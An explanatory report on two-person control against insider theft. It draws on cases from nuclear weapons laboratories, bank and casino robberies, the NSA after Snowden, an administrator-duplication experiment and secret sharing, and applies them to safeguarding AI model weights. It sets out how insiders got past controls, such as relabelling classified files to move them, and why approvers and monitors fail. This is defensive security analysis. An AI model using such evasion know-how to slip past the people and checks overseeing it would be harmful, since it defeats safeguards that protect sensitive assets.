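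At Los Alamos, a borrower could not take a disk from the library without the custodian, but was "solely responsible" for it afterwards. The system kept people from taking disks on their own and recorded who had each one, but it did not stop an approved borrower from misusing the contents.

The controls on new disks were weaker. Someone who made one had to take it to the custodian by the end of that working day, or by the end of the next day if they made it after hours. Until then, the custodian might not know it existed. The rule relied on employees to register their own disks, which a thief would not do. To close this gap, the laboratory would have had to control the copying itself, either with a second person or through the computer.

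Los Alamos also taught its staff about a custodian who was careless with a vault-type room, a secured room for storing classified items. The custodian went to lunch without setting the alarm, left the door unlocked for a few minutes, and forged a coworker's initials on a security form. Coworkers were reluctant to mention the custodian's poor habits. The custodian's organization also let workers leave some rooms locked but unalarmed for up to an hour, without approval from DOE's local office. A second-signature rule might not have helped much, because the custodian forged initials and coworkers were reluctant to speak up.

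The three laboratories have no published two-person rule for system administrators, although the National Security Agency later adopted one for its own administrators. This gap in the public record is serious because administrators can often override the file permissions that enforce need to know on a network, so one dishonest administrator could do more damage than many dishonest readers.

### The Human Reliability Program

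Two-person control depends on both people being fit for the job and unwilling to conspire. DOE checks this through its Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712). It screens anyone who holds or applies for a designated post for mental disorders, alcohol and drug abuse, and anything else that might be a security or safety concern.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of HRP positions* lists the jobs that require certification. They include jobs with access to Category I special nuclear material (the quantities that need the most protection) or responsibility for moving or guarding it. People who work on, protect or transport nuclear explosives also need certification, as do people with access to information about weaknesses in how weapons or material are protected during transport. A final provision covers other jobs that could significantly affect national security.

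The Code of Federal Regulations requires a person to be certified before starting these duties and to renew the certification at least every 12 months. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work. The regulations also require a yearly supervisory review, medical assessment and management evaluation, with drug and alcohol testing. An ordinary clearance does not involve such frequent checks on a person's health and behavior.

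Access to weapon data does not normally bring someone into the program. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describe access in physical terms, such as being close enough to a nuclear explosive to steal it or tamper with it, so reading a complete weapon design does not count. The only data the list of posts mentions are those on weaknesses in transport protection. Sigma 14 data concern ways that someone might misuse a weapon, but the August 2026 order on them does not require their readers to join the program. DOE could still use the final provision to include a particular job that involves only data.

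DOE also has a check aimed more directly at espionage. Its orders on Sigmas 14, 15 and 20 all refer to the Counterintelligence Evaluation Program, under which the department gives polygraph tests. The orders do not specify which readers must take one.

Enrolling every reader of weapon data in the Human Reliability Program would go against current Department of Energy (DOE) policy, which requires contractors to enroll only the minimum number of people they need and to review the list periodically. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, also included the program's regulation among those that could lawfully have a conditional expiration date. The August orders still rely on the program.

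There is some evidence that close personnel checks make it harder to keep researchers. At Livermore, staff who work with dangerous biological agents have had security clearances and yearly psychological evaluations, and laboratory managers have had to question each person's previous managers at length. In an article that Pedersen cites, Livermore's manager for these agents said that talented new researchers "suffer a rude shock". This was one manager's impression, with no figures on how many people left.

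### Coercion and collusion

Pedersen suggests three questions for anyone designing a two-person system:

1. What is the threat to the asset, including the threat from insiders?
2. How should the safeguard be designed around that threat?
3. How does the organization know that the two people are protecting their own access?

A safeguard can be a physical device, such as a safe with two locks, or a procedure, such as a requirement for two signatures. In most of Pedersen's historical cases, the thieves got past the people and left the devices intact.

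In 1855 a British railway company was sending gold from London toward Paris in safes that each had two locks with different keys. A thief named Edward Ager got a wax impression of one key from a railway employee. He was able to make an impression of the other himself because staff in Folkestone kept it in an unlocked cupboard. When the gold reached France, one box was about 40 pounds too light. The full story came out only when Ager confessed 16 months later.

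In 1983, opening the vault at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near London's Heathrow Airport required two guards, who each knew part of the combination and held keys. But a colleague had given a gang the key to the front door, details of the alarm, and the identities of the two guards. Six armed men entered, poured flammable liquid over the guards, threatened them until they opened the vault, and took three tons of gold.

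In December 2004, criminals in Northern Ireland took hostages from the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast, both of whom had keys to the vault. The two men went to work as usual the next day, waited for their colleagues to leave, and let the robbers in. The gang stole £26.5 million. A court later acquitted one of the officials of conspiring in the robbery.

In both robberies, the gang had to control two people instead of one. That made the crime harder and may have discouraged less capable thieves, but it did not stop criminals willing to threaten lives. Adding more people does not necessarily help. In 2007 a security technician at a California casino forced his way into the vault with a gun, tied up four employees and left with more than $1 million.

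Some measures make collusion harder. Casinos have people from unrelated departments observe the counting of money, often with a state official present. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends rotating the members of two-person teams so that they do not become complacent. Neither measure would help an employee whose family is being held hostage. Protecting against that kind of coercion requires keeping part of the system beyond the criminals' reach, for example by using a code known only to someone at another site.

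A two-person rule can also fail because people find it inconvenient. In 1904 a committee of American bankers complained that attendants at safe deposit companies often handled both keys to a customer's box, sometimes while the customer was out of sight. The committee blamed the attendants' "extreme courtesy" or the customers' laziness.

These cases are better evidence of how two-person control fails than of how often it fails. Pedersen worked from published accounts, and a successful robbery is far more likely to be reported than one an employee abandoned for lack of an accomplice.

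### Resistance in biology laboratories

Biology laboratories resemble weapons design offices more than bank vaults do, because researchers need the dangerous material for their daily work. Many biology researchers have opposed two-person rules. Pedersen describes a study by Army researchers who found that the rule used by nuclear and chemical weapons units was very expensive and that their own laboratories were too small for the extra people. They preferred cameras or a supervisor who moved from room to room.

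In 2009 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also concluded that video could be better than a second person at detecting and deterring wrongdoing. It described the two-person rule as "onerous", costly and physically dangerous for the second person, and warned that treating everyone as a suspect hurt morale. Even so, it thought the rule might improve protection against insiders. In 2009 and again in 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, opposed making the rule a national requirement and preferred to let each laboratory decide.

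The objectors knew the work, so their objections deserve weight, but they also had an interest in avoiding the rule. Pedersen gives no measurements of how much research the rule delayed. Cameras cannot stop a theft unless someone is watching and able to intervene.

Laboratories can also track the material instead of the people, but this works only if someone checks the inventory. In January 2009 a researcher left Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory with 22 vials from its Ebola research. Laboratory officials did not know the vials were missing until May, when US customs officers found them in the trunk of his car. He told the officers he was starting a new job in the United States and did not want to begin his research all over again.

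## What investigations of lost weapons data found

The Canadian laboratory learned from customs officers that its vials were gone. Los Alamos learned almost as indirectly that one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, had copied much of its weapon design software. In March 1999, investigators who suspected Lee of a different leak searched his office and found a one-page list of computer files in a notebook. A physicist recognized from the descriptions that the files contained thermonuclear weapon data. According to the list, the files were in a directory on the laboratory's unclassified network. Some had been there for nearly six years.

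### Weapon design codes copied to tape

Lee worked in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons. Between 1993 and 1997 he copied design files to ten portable tapes. The files included programs that simulate nuclear explosions, data on how materials behave in them, and input files with the exact dimensions of particular weapons. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), the files totaled more than 800 megabytes. Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts in 2000. The government found no direct evidence that he had given the files to another country, and the judge apologized to him for the nine months he had spent in jail before the plea.

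This is the nearest precedent for copied model weights. The files were a working tool that someone could install elsewhere, and copying them left the originals in place, so nobody noticed. One program could run unchanged on an ordinary workstation. A recipient would still have needed expert help, probably more than someone running a stolen AI model would. Stephen Younger, who directed nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that the files could change the global strategic balance if used by someone who knew how. Prosecutors described the material as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, while the Congressional Research Service's *China* describes it as not classified at the time.

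The laboratory's main control was to divide its computers into partitions, as described in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Indictment* (1999). Only people with Q clearances could use the secure partition, while the open partition required no clearance. Both used the same storage system, which kept users on the open side from reading files marked as classified. Scientists often moved unclassified work to the secure side to use its more powerful machines, then moved the results back. Before moving a file back, they had to check that it was unclassified and mark it that way themselves.

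The computer accepted whatever classification label the user gave a file. According to the prosecution's account in *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), Lee typed a command that labeled classified files as unclassified, then sent them through the machine that handled transfers to the open side. Some attempts failed, and he spent hours finding ways around the obstacles, but no one else had to approve the transfer. Copying the files to tape took nearly 40 hours over 70 days.

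A second control did involve another person, because in 1993 and 1994 scientists in X Division had no tape drives of their own and needed a division computer specialist to make a tape. Lee instead went to a colleague in another division, who showed him how to use a tape drive there and let him use the colleague's access number. The computer attached to that drive could not reach the secure partition, but the files were already on the open partition by then.

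Los Alamos split the storage system into separate open and secure networks in 1995, which should have made the original method harder. By 1997, however, the laboratory allowed users to attach tape drives directly to secure computers. Lee made his tenth tape that way, without moving the files to the open network or asking anyone for help.

Despite need-to-know rules, Lee could also open much more data than his assignments required. Reno and Freeh told Congress that he was not directly working on a significant amount of the data he collected, and that his colleagues were ready to testify that he had no job-related reason to assemble it. According to Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000), his lawyer suggested that a scientist might move files to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night, and pointed out that Lee's files were behind three passwords.

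The laboratory also had a monitoring system, NADIR, which flagged Lee's transfers in 1993. Jackson, Stallings and colleagues describe how it compiled a weekly profile of each user, compared it with rules for suspicious behavior, and reported anomalies to security auditors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an official who knew about Lee's activity neither acted on it nor told counterintelligence staff. DOE later explained that NADIR was new, that it flagged an average of 180 users a week, and that many scientists were moving data because of a change in the computer system. At that rate, the auditors would have received more than 9,000 alerts a year.

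The committee suggested making the list manageable by checking it against the names of people already under investigation. Lee became one of them in April 1994, while he was still moving files. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Handling of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Investigation* (2000) found that logs of his transfers existed at the time and that weapon scientists would have recognized the file names, but nobody asked them to look. When the FBI considered searching his computer in 1996, agents concluded they needed a court order, although Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring.

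The laboratory also failed to keep his access revoked. In December 1998 it barred Lee from his section of X Division, and he tried five times that evening to get in, without success. In January he asked the computer help desk to restore his account. The staff did not know why it was blocked, so they reactivated it, and he used it to delete files. Investigators never accounted for seven of the tapes, and during plea negotiations Lee disclosed that he had made further copies.

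After the case became public, DOE put tamper-proof seals over hard drives and began scanning outgoing email for classified content. It also required two people to authorize the transfer of even an unclassified file from a classified computer. This rule addressed the weakness in the partition system, because the person who wanted to move a file could no longer decide alone whether it could be moved.

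### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of specialists who find and disable nuclear devices, kept laptop hard drives in a vault in X Division. On May 7, 2000, during a check prompted by a fire, staff noticed two were missing. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held sensitive information on nuclear weapons and improvised devices. The laboratory's director learned of the loss on June 1. On June 16, the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside the division's security perimeter but outside the vault.

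The House Committee on Commerce's *Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000) records a July hearing at which Fred Upton, the subcommittee's chairman, said that 26 people had unrestricted access to the vault and could take the drives without creating a written record. His staff's interviews indicated that about half of them, including the vault's custodian, were not on the team and had no need to know what was on the drives. Los Alamos had not changed the combination since 1996, although its rules required a change whenever the access list changed, so people who had left the programs might still have been able to get in.

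Two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, conducted a separate review for the president and the energy secretary. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton 2000) did not establish how the drives left the vault, where they had been, or whether anyone had copied them. The drives were missing for at least six weeks and possibly for five months. At the House hearing, Representative Bart Stupak said that the FBI and DOE suspected sloppy handling and an attempted cover-up, not espionage. Baker and Hamilton avoided interviewing anyone investigators had linked to the loss, so they based their explanation on the condition of the laboratory, not on evidence about the event.

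They found that staff had broken clear rules. Nobody had accounted for the removal of the drives, and nobody reported the loss within the required eight hours. Some employees argued that the drives were not "missing" until May 30, when colleagues confirmed that the team had not sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Laboratory managers rejected this argument. Baker and Hamilton thought that if employees considered a three-week delay acceptable, they either did not understand or did not respect the rules.

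DOE and the laboratory were also confused about who was responsible for the team's security. Some DOE officials thought the laboratory's managers were, while the managers thought DOE was. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, was responsible under its contract, but the former chair of its own advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this.

Baker and Hamilton described DOE's policies as generally rigorous and perhaps too numerous, while DOE's own inspectors called them vague in *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000). Both descriptions can be right, because the many rules left out some basic matters. For example, they required access controls at vaults but did not specify a log of who went in and out. Inspectors found that sites under pressure to save money often did the minimum. The same risk exists under DOE's August 2026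 security order, which leaves many details to site plans.

The drives also exposed a weakness in how officials classified collections. Many interviewees thought the documents on the drives were correctly classified as Secret Restricted Data. Baker and Hamilton accepted this but concluded that having so many together in a portable form changed the risk. They recommended encrypting such collections and classifying them by their combined sensitivity. Their other proposals included sign-out procedures, separate vaults for different programs, and consideration of two-person rules. They also suggested that the team use secure communications in the field instead of carrying drives.

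DOE had already ordered some of these measures in June, including records of vault entries and exits. The missing drives were not encrypted, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), and the department now required encryption for drives of this kind. Los Alamos planned to add bar codes, but Stupak objected that these would let the laboratory count items without showing who had them, while the public library in his hometown could do both.

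Baker and Hamilton found that the combined effects of the Lee case, the fire and the investigation of the drives had devastated morale and productivity. Agents had put crime-scene tape in the workspace, and some employees had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. Rules changed often and without consultation. In one case, employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. One employee said that the laboratory had lost half of its computing-science staff in three years because of the emphasis on punishment, but Baker and Hamilton reported this claim without checking it. Overall, they concluded that a perfect security system is useless to a laboratory that can no longer do work worth protecting.

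### Accountability for classified documents

A formal accountability system might have shown who had the drives. DOE once had such a system for most of its weapon documents, under 1980 rules that required numbering, receipts and reports. It ended formal accountability for Secret matter through decisions in 1991 and 1992, and for Top Secret matter in 1998. These changes followed executive orders and the practice of other agencies. Some officials objected at the time, as did the office that then inspected security.

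The change saved work because employees no longer had to get permission for each copy, number it, or sign receipts, and sites no longer had to carry out inventories that could cover millions of documents. But the department could no longer tell whether a particular document was missing, who had last had it, or whether someone had destroyed it. By 2000, Livermore tracked about five thousand of its roughly one million classified documents.

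All three laboratories kept parts of their old accountability systems for Top Secret documents, and Sandia's New Mexico site kept a full one. In March 1999 the three directors jointly asked DOE to restore accountability for Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data, even though their laboratories would have had to pay for the paperwork. They argued that counterintelligence investigations were much harder when nobody could establish who had seen a design.

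After the drives disappeared, DOE restored accountability only for computer media that held collections of weapon design and testing data in Sigmas 1, 2, 14 or 15. This was a sensible place to start because the department's rules had treated a hard drive like a single paper document, although one drive could hold the equivalent of thousands. By 2008 Los Alamos tracked every disk or tape with Secret Restricted Data on it, but it did not track paper documents the same way.

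Inspectors acknowledged that accountability would not stop a determined insider. At Livermore and Sandia, few measures prevented an employee from copying a classified document, even an accountable one, and the inventory would still balance afterwards. The inspectors proposed limiting access to copiers and data transfer devices, and requiring two people for some activities involving media that held large amounts of data. They also wanted DOE to define need to know more precisely, because some Livermore divisions had decided that everyone in the division needed everything in a large vault, and no order explicitly forbade this.

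### The disks of 2004

Poor records at Los Alamos made it hard to account for storage devices. In October 2002, workers found a security bar code assigned to an empty metal carrier that might once have held a hard drive. The employee who had attached the code admitted he had not looked inside, so officials said they might never know whether a drive was missing, according to OODA Loop (2003). The following year, the laboratory lost track of ten classified disks. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reported that staff might have destroyed them as intended without logging it.

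In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two more classified disks missing, and its director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham soon extended the halt to activities using classified removable media at every DOE site, as Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported. By then a full inventory at Sandia had found one floppy disk missing, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk* (2004).

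The two Los Alamos disks had never existed. Mason's *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed* describes a DOE memorandum of January 2005, which concluded that staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to make but never made. The FBI reached the same conclusion in a separate investigation, according to NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*. DOE still called the weaknesses severe. It cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, CBS News reported.

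The missing disks were only part of the reason for the shutdown. A laser had partially blinded a student a few weeks earlier, and laboratory officials said employees had disregarded procedures and attempted a cover-up in both cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the consequences of the shutdown in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The report describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

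| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | Late August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified removable media | October 2004 to February 2005 |

Some critical work continued throughout under special supervision, and part of it did not return to normal until May 2005.

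Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and NNSA estimated up to $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory had not asked employees to record the hours they spent on the shutdown. Los Alamos based its estimate on the share of each unit's activities at each risk level and left out most support costs. NNSA included support costs but counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted, even if most of the staff were back at work. The true cost is probably between the two figures, but nobody can calculate it or determine how much was due to the disks and how much to safety.

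The delay to research was smaller than the cost suggests. Several weapons programs postponed milestones, which left scientists less time to analyze tests or correct problems. But only one major delivery date changed, and program managers told GAO that almost all programs had caught up by the end of September 2005.

The shutdown also gave Los Alamos time to take inventory of its classified removable media, about 35,000 disks, drives and similar items. Staff destroyed about 15,000 that the laboratory decided it didn't need, more than 40 percent of the total, and moved the remaining 20,000 to 20 central vaults run by a small number of security specialists. Destroying an unneeded disk removes the risk of losing it and has little effect on research.

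### Computers without disks

Abraham also wanted to eliminate the need for disks by converting DOE's classified computing to disk-free workstations, a plan described in Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004). These workstations have no removable drive and get their software and files over a network from a central server. The user can work on a design, but the stored copy stays on the server, which the laboratory can keep in a locked room.

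Diskless workstations replaced rules about handling disks with a physical limit on making them. Under the old system, an employee who made a disk had to label it, register it, lock it up and eventually record its destruction. The cases at Los Alamos included mistakes at several of these steps. Someone at a diskless workstation cannot make a disk, so there is nothing to register or lose. This gives employees less to do and removes an easy way for a dishonest one to take large files. The burden falls mainly on the laboratory, which has to build a reliable network and server.

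Peter Stockton, a former DOE official at a watchdog group, doubted that the plan would solve the problem. That summer, Los Alamos confirmed that employees had been emailing classified information from unclassified computers for several months. Removing disk drives from the classified machines would not stop someone from typing a secret into an unclassified one, or limit what server administrators could do.

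By 2008 Los Alamos had just over 4,300 pieces of accountable classified media, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). This was about an eighth of the total before the 2004 shutdown. The drop shows that a weapons laboratory can work with far fewer disks. GAO did not separate the effect of diskless computers from that of destroying old media, so the figure does not show how much the diskless computers contributed.

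### The thumb drive of 2006

In October 2006 officials discovered that a contract employee had copied classified information to a USB thumb drive and taken it out of Los Alamos along with other classified documents. The laboratory had by then spent two years reducing and centralizing its removable media, but at least one computer with classified data could still write to a portable device. The laboratory also could not use its inventory to detect the loss of an unregistered device.

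An inventory would also have been unlikely to show that the documents were missing, because Los Alamos had millions of classified documents and most were outside any formal accountability system. Guards could have searched people as they left, but DOE inspectors had noted in 2000 that the laboratories they visited made little provision for random searches.

In July 2007 the energy secretary issued a compliance order requiring the laboratory to correct both the management failures behind the incident and older weaknesses in its handling of classified information. GAO approved of the continuing effort to put documents and media in fewer, better-protected rooms, but was less impressed by the plans for sustaining the improvement. The actions under the order were due to end in December 2008, and the laboratory still had weaknesses in its process for making sure it finished correcting security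 problems. A new contractor had taken over only months before the discovery, so the case is weak evidence about whether changing the management helped.

### Undetected losses and deterred thefts

GAO reported in 2008 that Los Alamos had recorded 57 incidents in recent years that compromised or might have compromised classified information, 37 of them in the most serious category. The count includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. A search for evidence of another leak exposed Lee's copying, and a fire led staff to check the vault in 2000. Without those events, both losses might have gone undetected for much longer. Nobody can estimate from such cases how many copies employees made without being caught.

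The records are just as uninformative about deterrence. An employee who decided against taking a drive because a custodian would notice left no record, so a control that prevented many thefts could look useless in a collection of case reports. None of the four cases established that a foreign government had received the data. The cases are much better evidence about carelessness and employees who broke rules than about how well the controls would work against a professional spy.

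Even a change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. One Los Alamos employee told Baker and Hamilton that DOE's regional office had encouraged people to report more violations in the late 1990s, and that after reports rose sharply, officials "started coming after us." Another said that a year earlier he would have tried to work with the security staff, but now he would not talk to anybody.

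## Audits and experiments on two-person control of computers

Investigators at Los Alamos usually started after something had gone missing, but auditors can check a control before that happens. In June 2013, journalists began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In response, the agency tried to introduce two-person control across its computer centers, which gave auditors a large control to check.

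### The NSA after Snowden

Snowden had worked as a system administrator, so he could open far more than an ordinary user could. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, he copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013 while working as a contractor in Hawaii. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reported that the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, a growing number of them contractors. The NSA planned to require a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information, according to *Sysadmins in the Spotlight*, an article from the computing association USENIX.

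The response grew into 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress it had completed 34 of them. Congress wanted an independent check, so in 2016 the inspector general's auditors examined seven measures they thought mattered most for controlling powerful users. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data center, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University.

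| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Create a new system of administration with tiers of access | Implemented |
| Count the administrators and remove privileges from people who do not need them | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require administrators to pass a two-stage identity check | Partly implemented |
| Use software to monitor everyone with privileged access | Not effectively implemented |
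| Reduce the number of people with privileged access | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents, who may move files on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

The two-person rule applied to rooms, and at three of the four sites, all except headquarters, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside those rooms. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the keys and did not adequately supervise people once they were inside. Two people could therefore follow the rule when entering, and one could still reach a machine while the other was looking elsewhere.

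The NSA had reportedly planned a second check on each attempt to open a sensitive file, but none of the seven measures was such a check. The government blacked out most of the other 33 measures before releasing the audit, so the public cannot tell whether the agency ever introduced one.

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the number in a spreadsheet that they could no longer produce, and their list of data transfer agents had become corrupted. In the summer of 2013, the agency withdrew privileges from a group of users and made them reapply by email. It then reported a reduction, but the auditors thought the resulting number should have been the baseline for one. The number of privileged users rose steadily afterwards. The number of data transfer agents also rose for a year after a similar exercise in early 2014.

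The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy with measurable goals. The NSA's chief information officer replied that the agency had acted fast because the danger was urgent, and the NSA called its progress "a good news story". Both accounts are plausible, but the agency had told Congress that some measures were complete when they were only partly in place. An AI company that reports on its own security could also mistakenly describe unfinished measures as complete, without intending to deceive anyone.

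The audit has limits as evidence. The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, so their findings may not hold for the whole agency. They checked whether the NSA had put the controls in place, but did not test whether the controls would stop a thief. The published version has no figures on how much the two-person rule slowed the work. The government also removed all three of the auditors' recommendations from that version, according to FCW's *Watchdog*, a news report on the declassified audit.

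In 2018, the NSA's inspector general still reported "many instances of non-compliance" with rules for protecting computers and data, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling*. For example, staff used flash drives without scanning them for viruses. The inspector general's report for October 2018 to March 2019 found that the NSA was not properly using two-person access controls for data centers and equipment rooms, according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls*. In February 2022, more than eight years after Snowden's disclosures, *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) listed the same failing in almost the same words. The inspector general may have been repeating an old finding that the NSA had yet to resolve, rather than reporting the result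 of a new inspection.

The NSA also had trouble enforcing need to know. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* describes a 2021 audit of reports that support military operations. Auditors found that the agency did not effectively manage who could see the restricted reports, so people without a need to know could read them. The NSA has money, expertise and a strong reason to avoid another leak like Snowden's, yet it spent years on a rule that is easy to state. A smaller organization should not assume it can adopt the rule in a few months.

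### Two administrators and one change

The NSA put its second person in the machine room. A few years earlier, researchers at Columbia University had tried to apply two-person control to the administrator's actual work. *Two-Person Control Administration*, a 2009 conference paper by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, describes their program, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), which makes two administrators do the same job separately and then compares the results.

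1. Each administrator opens a private copy of the system. Nothing done there affects the real one.
2. Each carries out the task, such as installing a program, without working in the other's copy.
3. ISE-T compares the files that the two have added, changed or deleted. It checks the contents and also who has permission to use them.
4. If the changes match, ISE-T applies them to the real system. If they differ, it shows both administrators the differences so that they can correct their work.

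The program keeps the original files in a layer that nobody can alter and records each administrator's changes in a separate layer on top, so it needs to compare only those changes rather than two entire computers. It ignores temporary files and each person's command history.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited nine experienced computer users with different amounts of practice as administrators. Each did eleven tasks on a copy of the Linux operating system. The researchers classed the results as equivalent for eight of the tasks, including upgrading the whole system and changing the time of a scheduled job.

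Two ordinary tasks failed the comparison although nobody had done anything wrong. Installing a remote-login service created a random encryption key, so each copy had a different key. In the other task, participants edited a configuration file to turn on a service, and some enabled it for two types of network connection while others enabled it for one. Some also added a comment, which changed the file but not how the computer behaved.

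For the last task, the researchers asked everyone to create a backdoor, a hidden way to get full control of the machine later. The participants chose different places and methods, so ISE-T flagged all nine backdoors.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The participants were not trying to match one another, and nobody had to hide a backdoor inside a legitimate change that a partner was also making. Nine people are too few to show how often two honest administrators would disagree. Even in the eight successful tasks, one person scheduled a daily job differently from the others, and people removed a program by two methods that left different files behind. In a real office, two administrators whose work differed in these ways would have had to stop and resolve the difference. The paper does not report how long that would take.

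ISE-T cannot stop two administrators who agree to create the same backdoor in the same place. Their changes would match, so the program would install the backdoor. A dishonest administrator might also succeed without a willing accomplice, because the two can confer when their results differ, and one could persuade the other that an extra change was part of the job.

Theft is a more basic problem because ISE-T compares changes, and someone can read a file and send it elsewhere without changing anything on the system. The participants could download software while working in their copies, so an administrator with the same connection might also be able to send files out. At an AI company, ISE-T would be much better at stopping a lone administrator from tampering with model weights than from stealing them.

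Potter and colleagues acknowledged that doing everything twice would be too expensive for many businesses, and suggested cheaper versions. A senior administrator could review a junior's finished changes without repeating the work. Or one administrator could act alone while the program kept a secure record of each change and the task that was supposed to require it, which an auditor would later compare. Working alone would let an administrator fix an urgent fault at night, but a malicious change would take effect before anyone reviewed it.

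### Dividing a key

To prevent a lone administrator from reading a file, an organization can encrypt it and give nobody the whole key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, now called secret sharing, that divides a secret, such as a key, into shares so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. This is better than cutting the key in half, because each half reveals part of the key, as it did on the old weapon locks.

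Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The method uses a clock numbered 0 to 10, on which 0 follows 10. Someone trusted to set up the system chooses a random step, here 3, and, starting at the secret, moves forward by that step once for each share.

- Alice's share is 8, because 5 plus 3 is 8.
- Bob's share is 0, because 8 plus 3 is 11, which is 0 on this clock.
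- Carol's share is 3, because 0 plus 3 is 3.

If Alice and Bob meet, they can see that moving from 8 to 0 takes three hours, so they go back three hours from Alice's 8 and get the secret, 5. On her own, Alice knows only that some step led from the secret to 8. If the step was 3, the secret is 5, but if the step was 4, the secret is 4. She can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone, because each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one possible step, and all the steps were equally likely.

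The shares are points on the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, calculated on the clock, and the secret is the value at x = 0. It takes two points to determine a line, so it takes two people to recover the secret. To require three people, the organizer uses a curve with a squared term, f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the secret and a and b are random. Real systems use an enormous clock so that nobody can find the secret by guessing.

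The method also protects against loss. If Carol leaves or forgets her share, Alice and Bob can still recover the secret.

Secret sharing already protects part of the internet. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, controls a root key that computers use to verify the records directing them to websites. When ICANN set up the system in 2010, it put the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. Each site had seven volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three had to take part before staff could use the key there. Seven other volunteers held shares of the key that protected the backup, and five of them could restore it.

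This is practical for the root key because staff need it only a few times a year, at ceremonies scheduled well in advance. An AI researcher may have to open several checkpoints in a day. Secret sharing also stops protecting a key once people have combined the shares, unless the key stays inside a device that uses it without revealing it, as ICANN's devices do. But a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model, and an administrator of that computer might be able to copy the weights then.

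### How likely are two disloyal people?

Two-person control works best when very few people have access. The following calculation shows why, though it is only illustrative because nobody knows how common disloyalty is. It assumes that each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal.

The chance that nobody in a group of n people is disloyal is 0.999ⁿ. The chance that exactly one person is disloyal is n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹. For 500 people, these chances are 60.6% and 30.3%, which leaves a 9% chance that at least two are disloyal.

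| People with access | At least one disloyal | At least two disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.03% |

If anyone in a group of 500 can copy a secret alone, there is a 39% chance that the group includes someone who would. Requiring two people to act together lowers the risk to 9%. Reducing the group to 25 without a two-person rule lowers it further, to 2.5%, and doing both lowers it to 0.03%.

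The table makes a two-person rule look weaker than it can be, because two disloyal people also have to find each other. Suppose a computer chooses the approver at random, and exactly two people in a group of 500 are disloyal. A request from one would reach the other about once in 500 attempts, and the rest would go to honest colleagues who might become suspicious. If employees can choose their own approvers, two conspirators can choose each other.

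### When the second person doesn't help

The calculation also assumes that an honest approver always stops a dishonest request. But almost every request is legitimate, so approvers get used to saying yes. Suppose they accept nine requests out of ten without looking. In the group of 500, the chance that a disloyal person's first request succeeds is then about 35%, only slightly below the 39% without a two-person rule. In the group of 25, it is about 2.2%. Routine approval therefore removes most of the benefit of the second person, but not the benefit of a small group.

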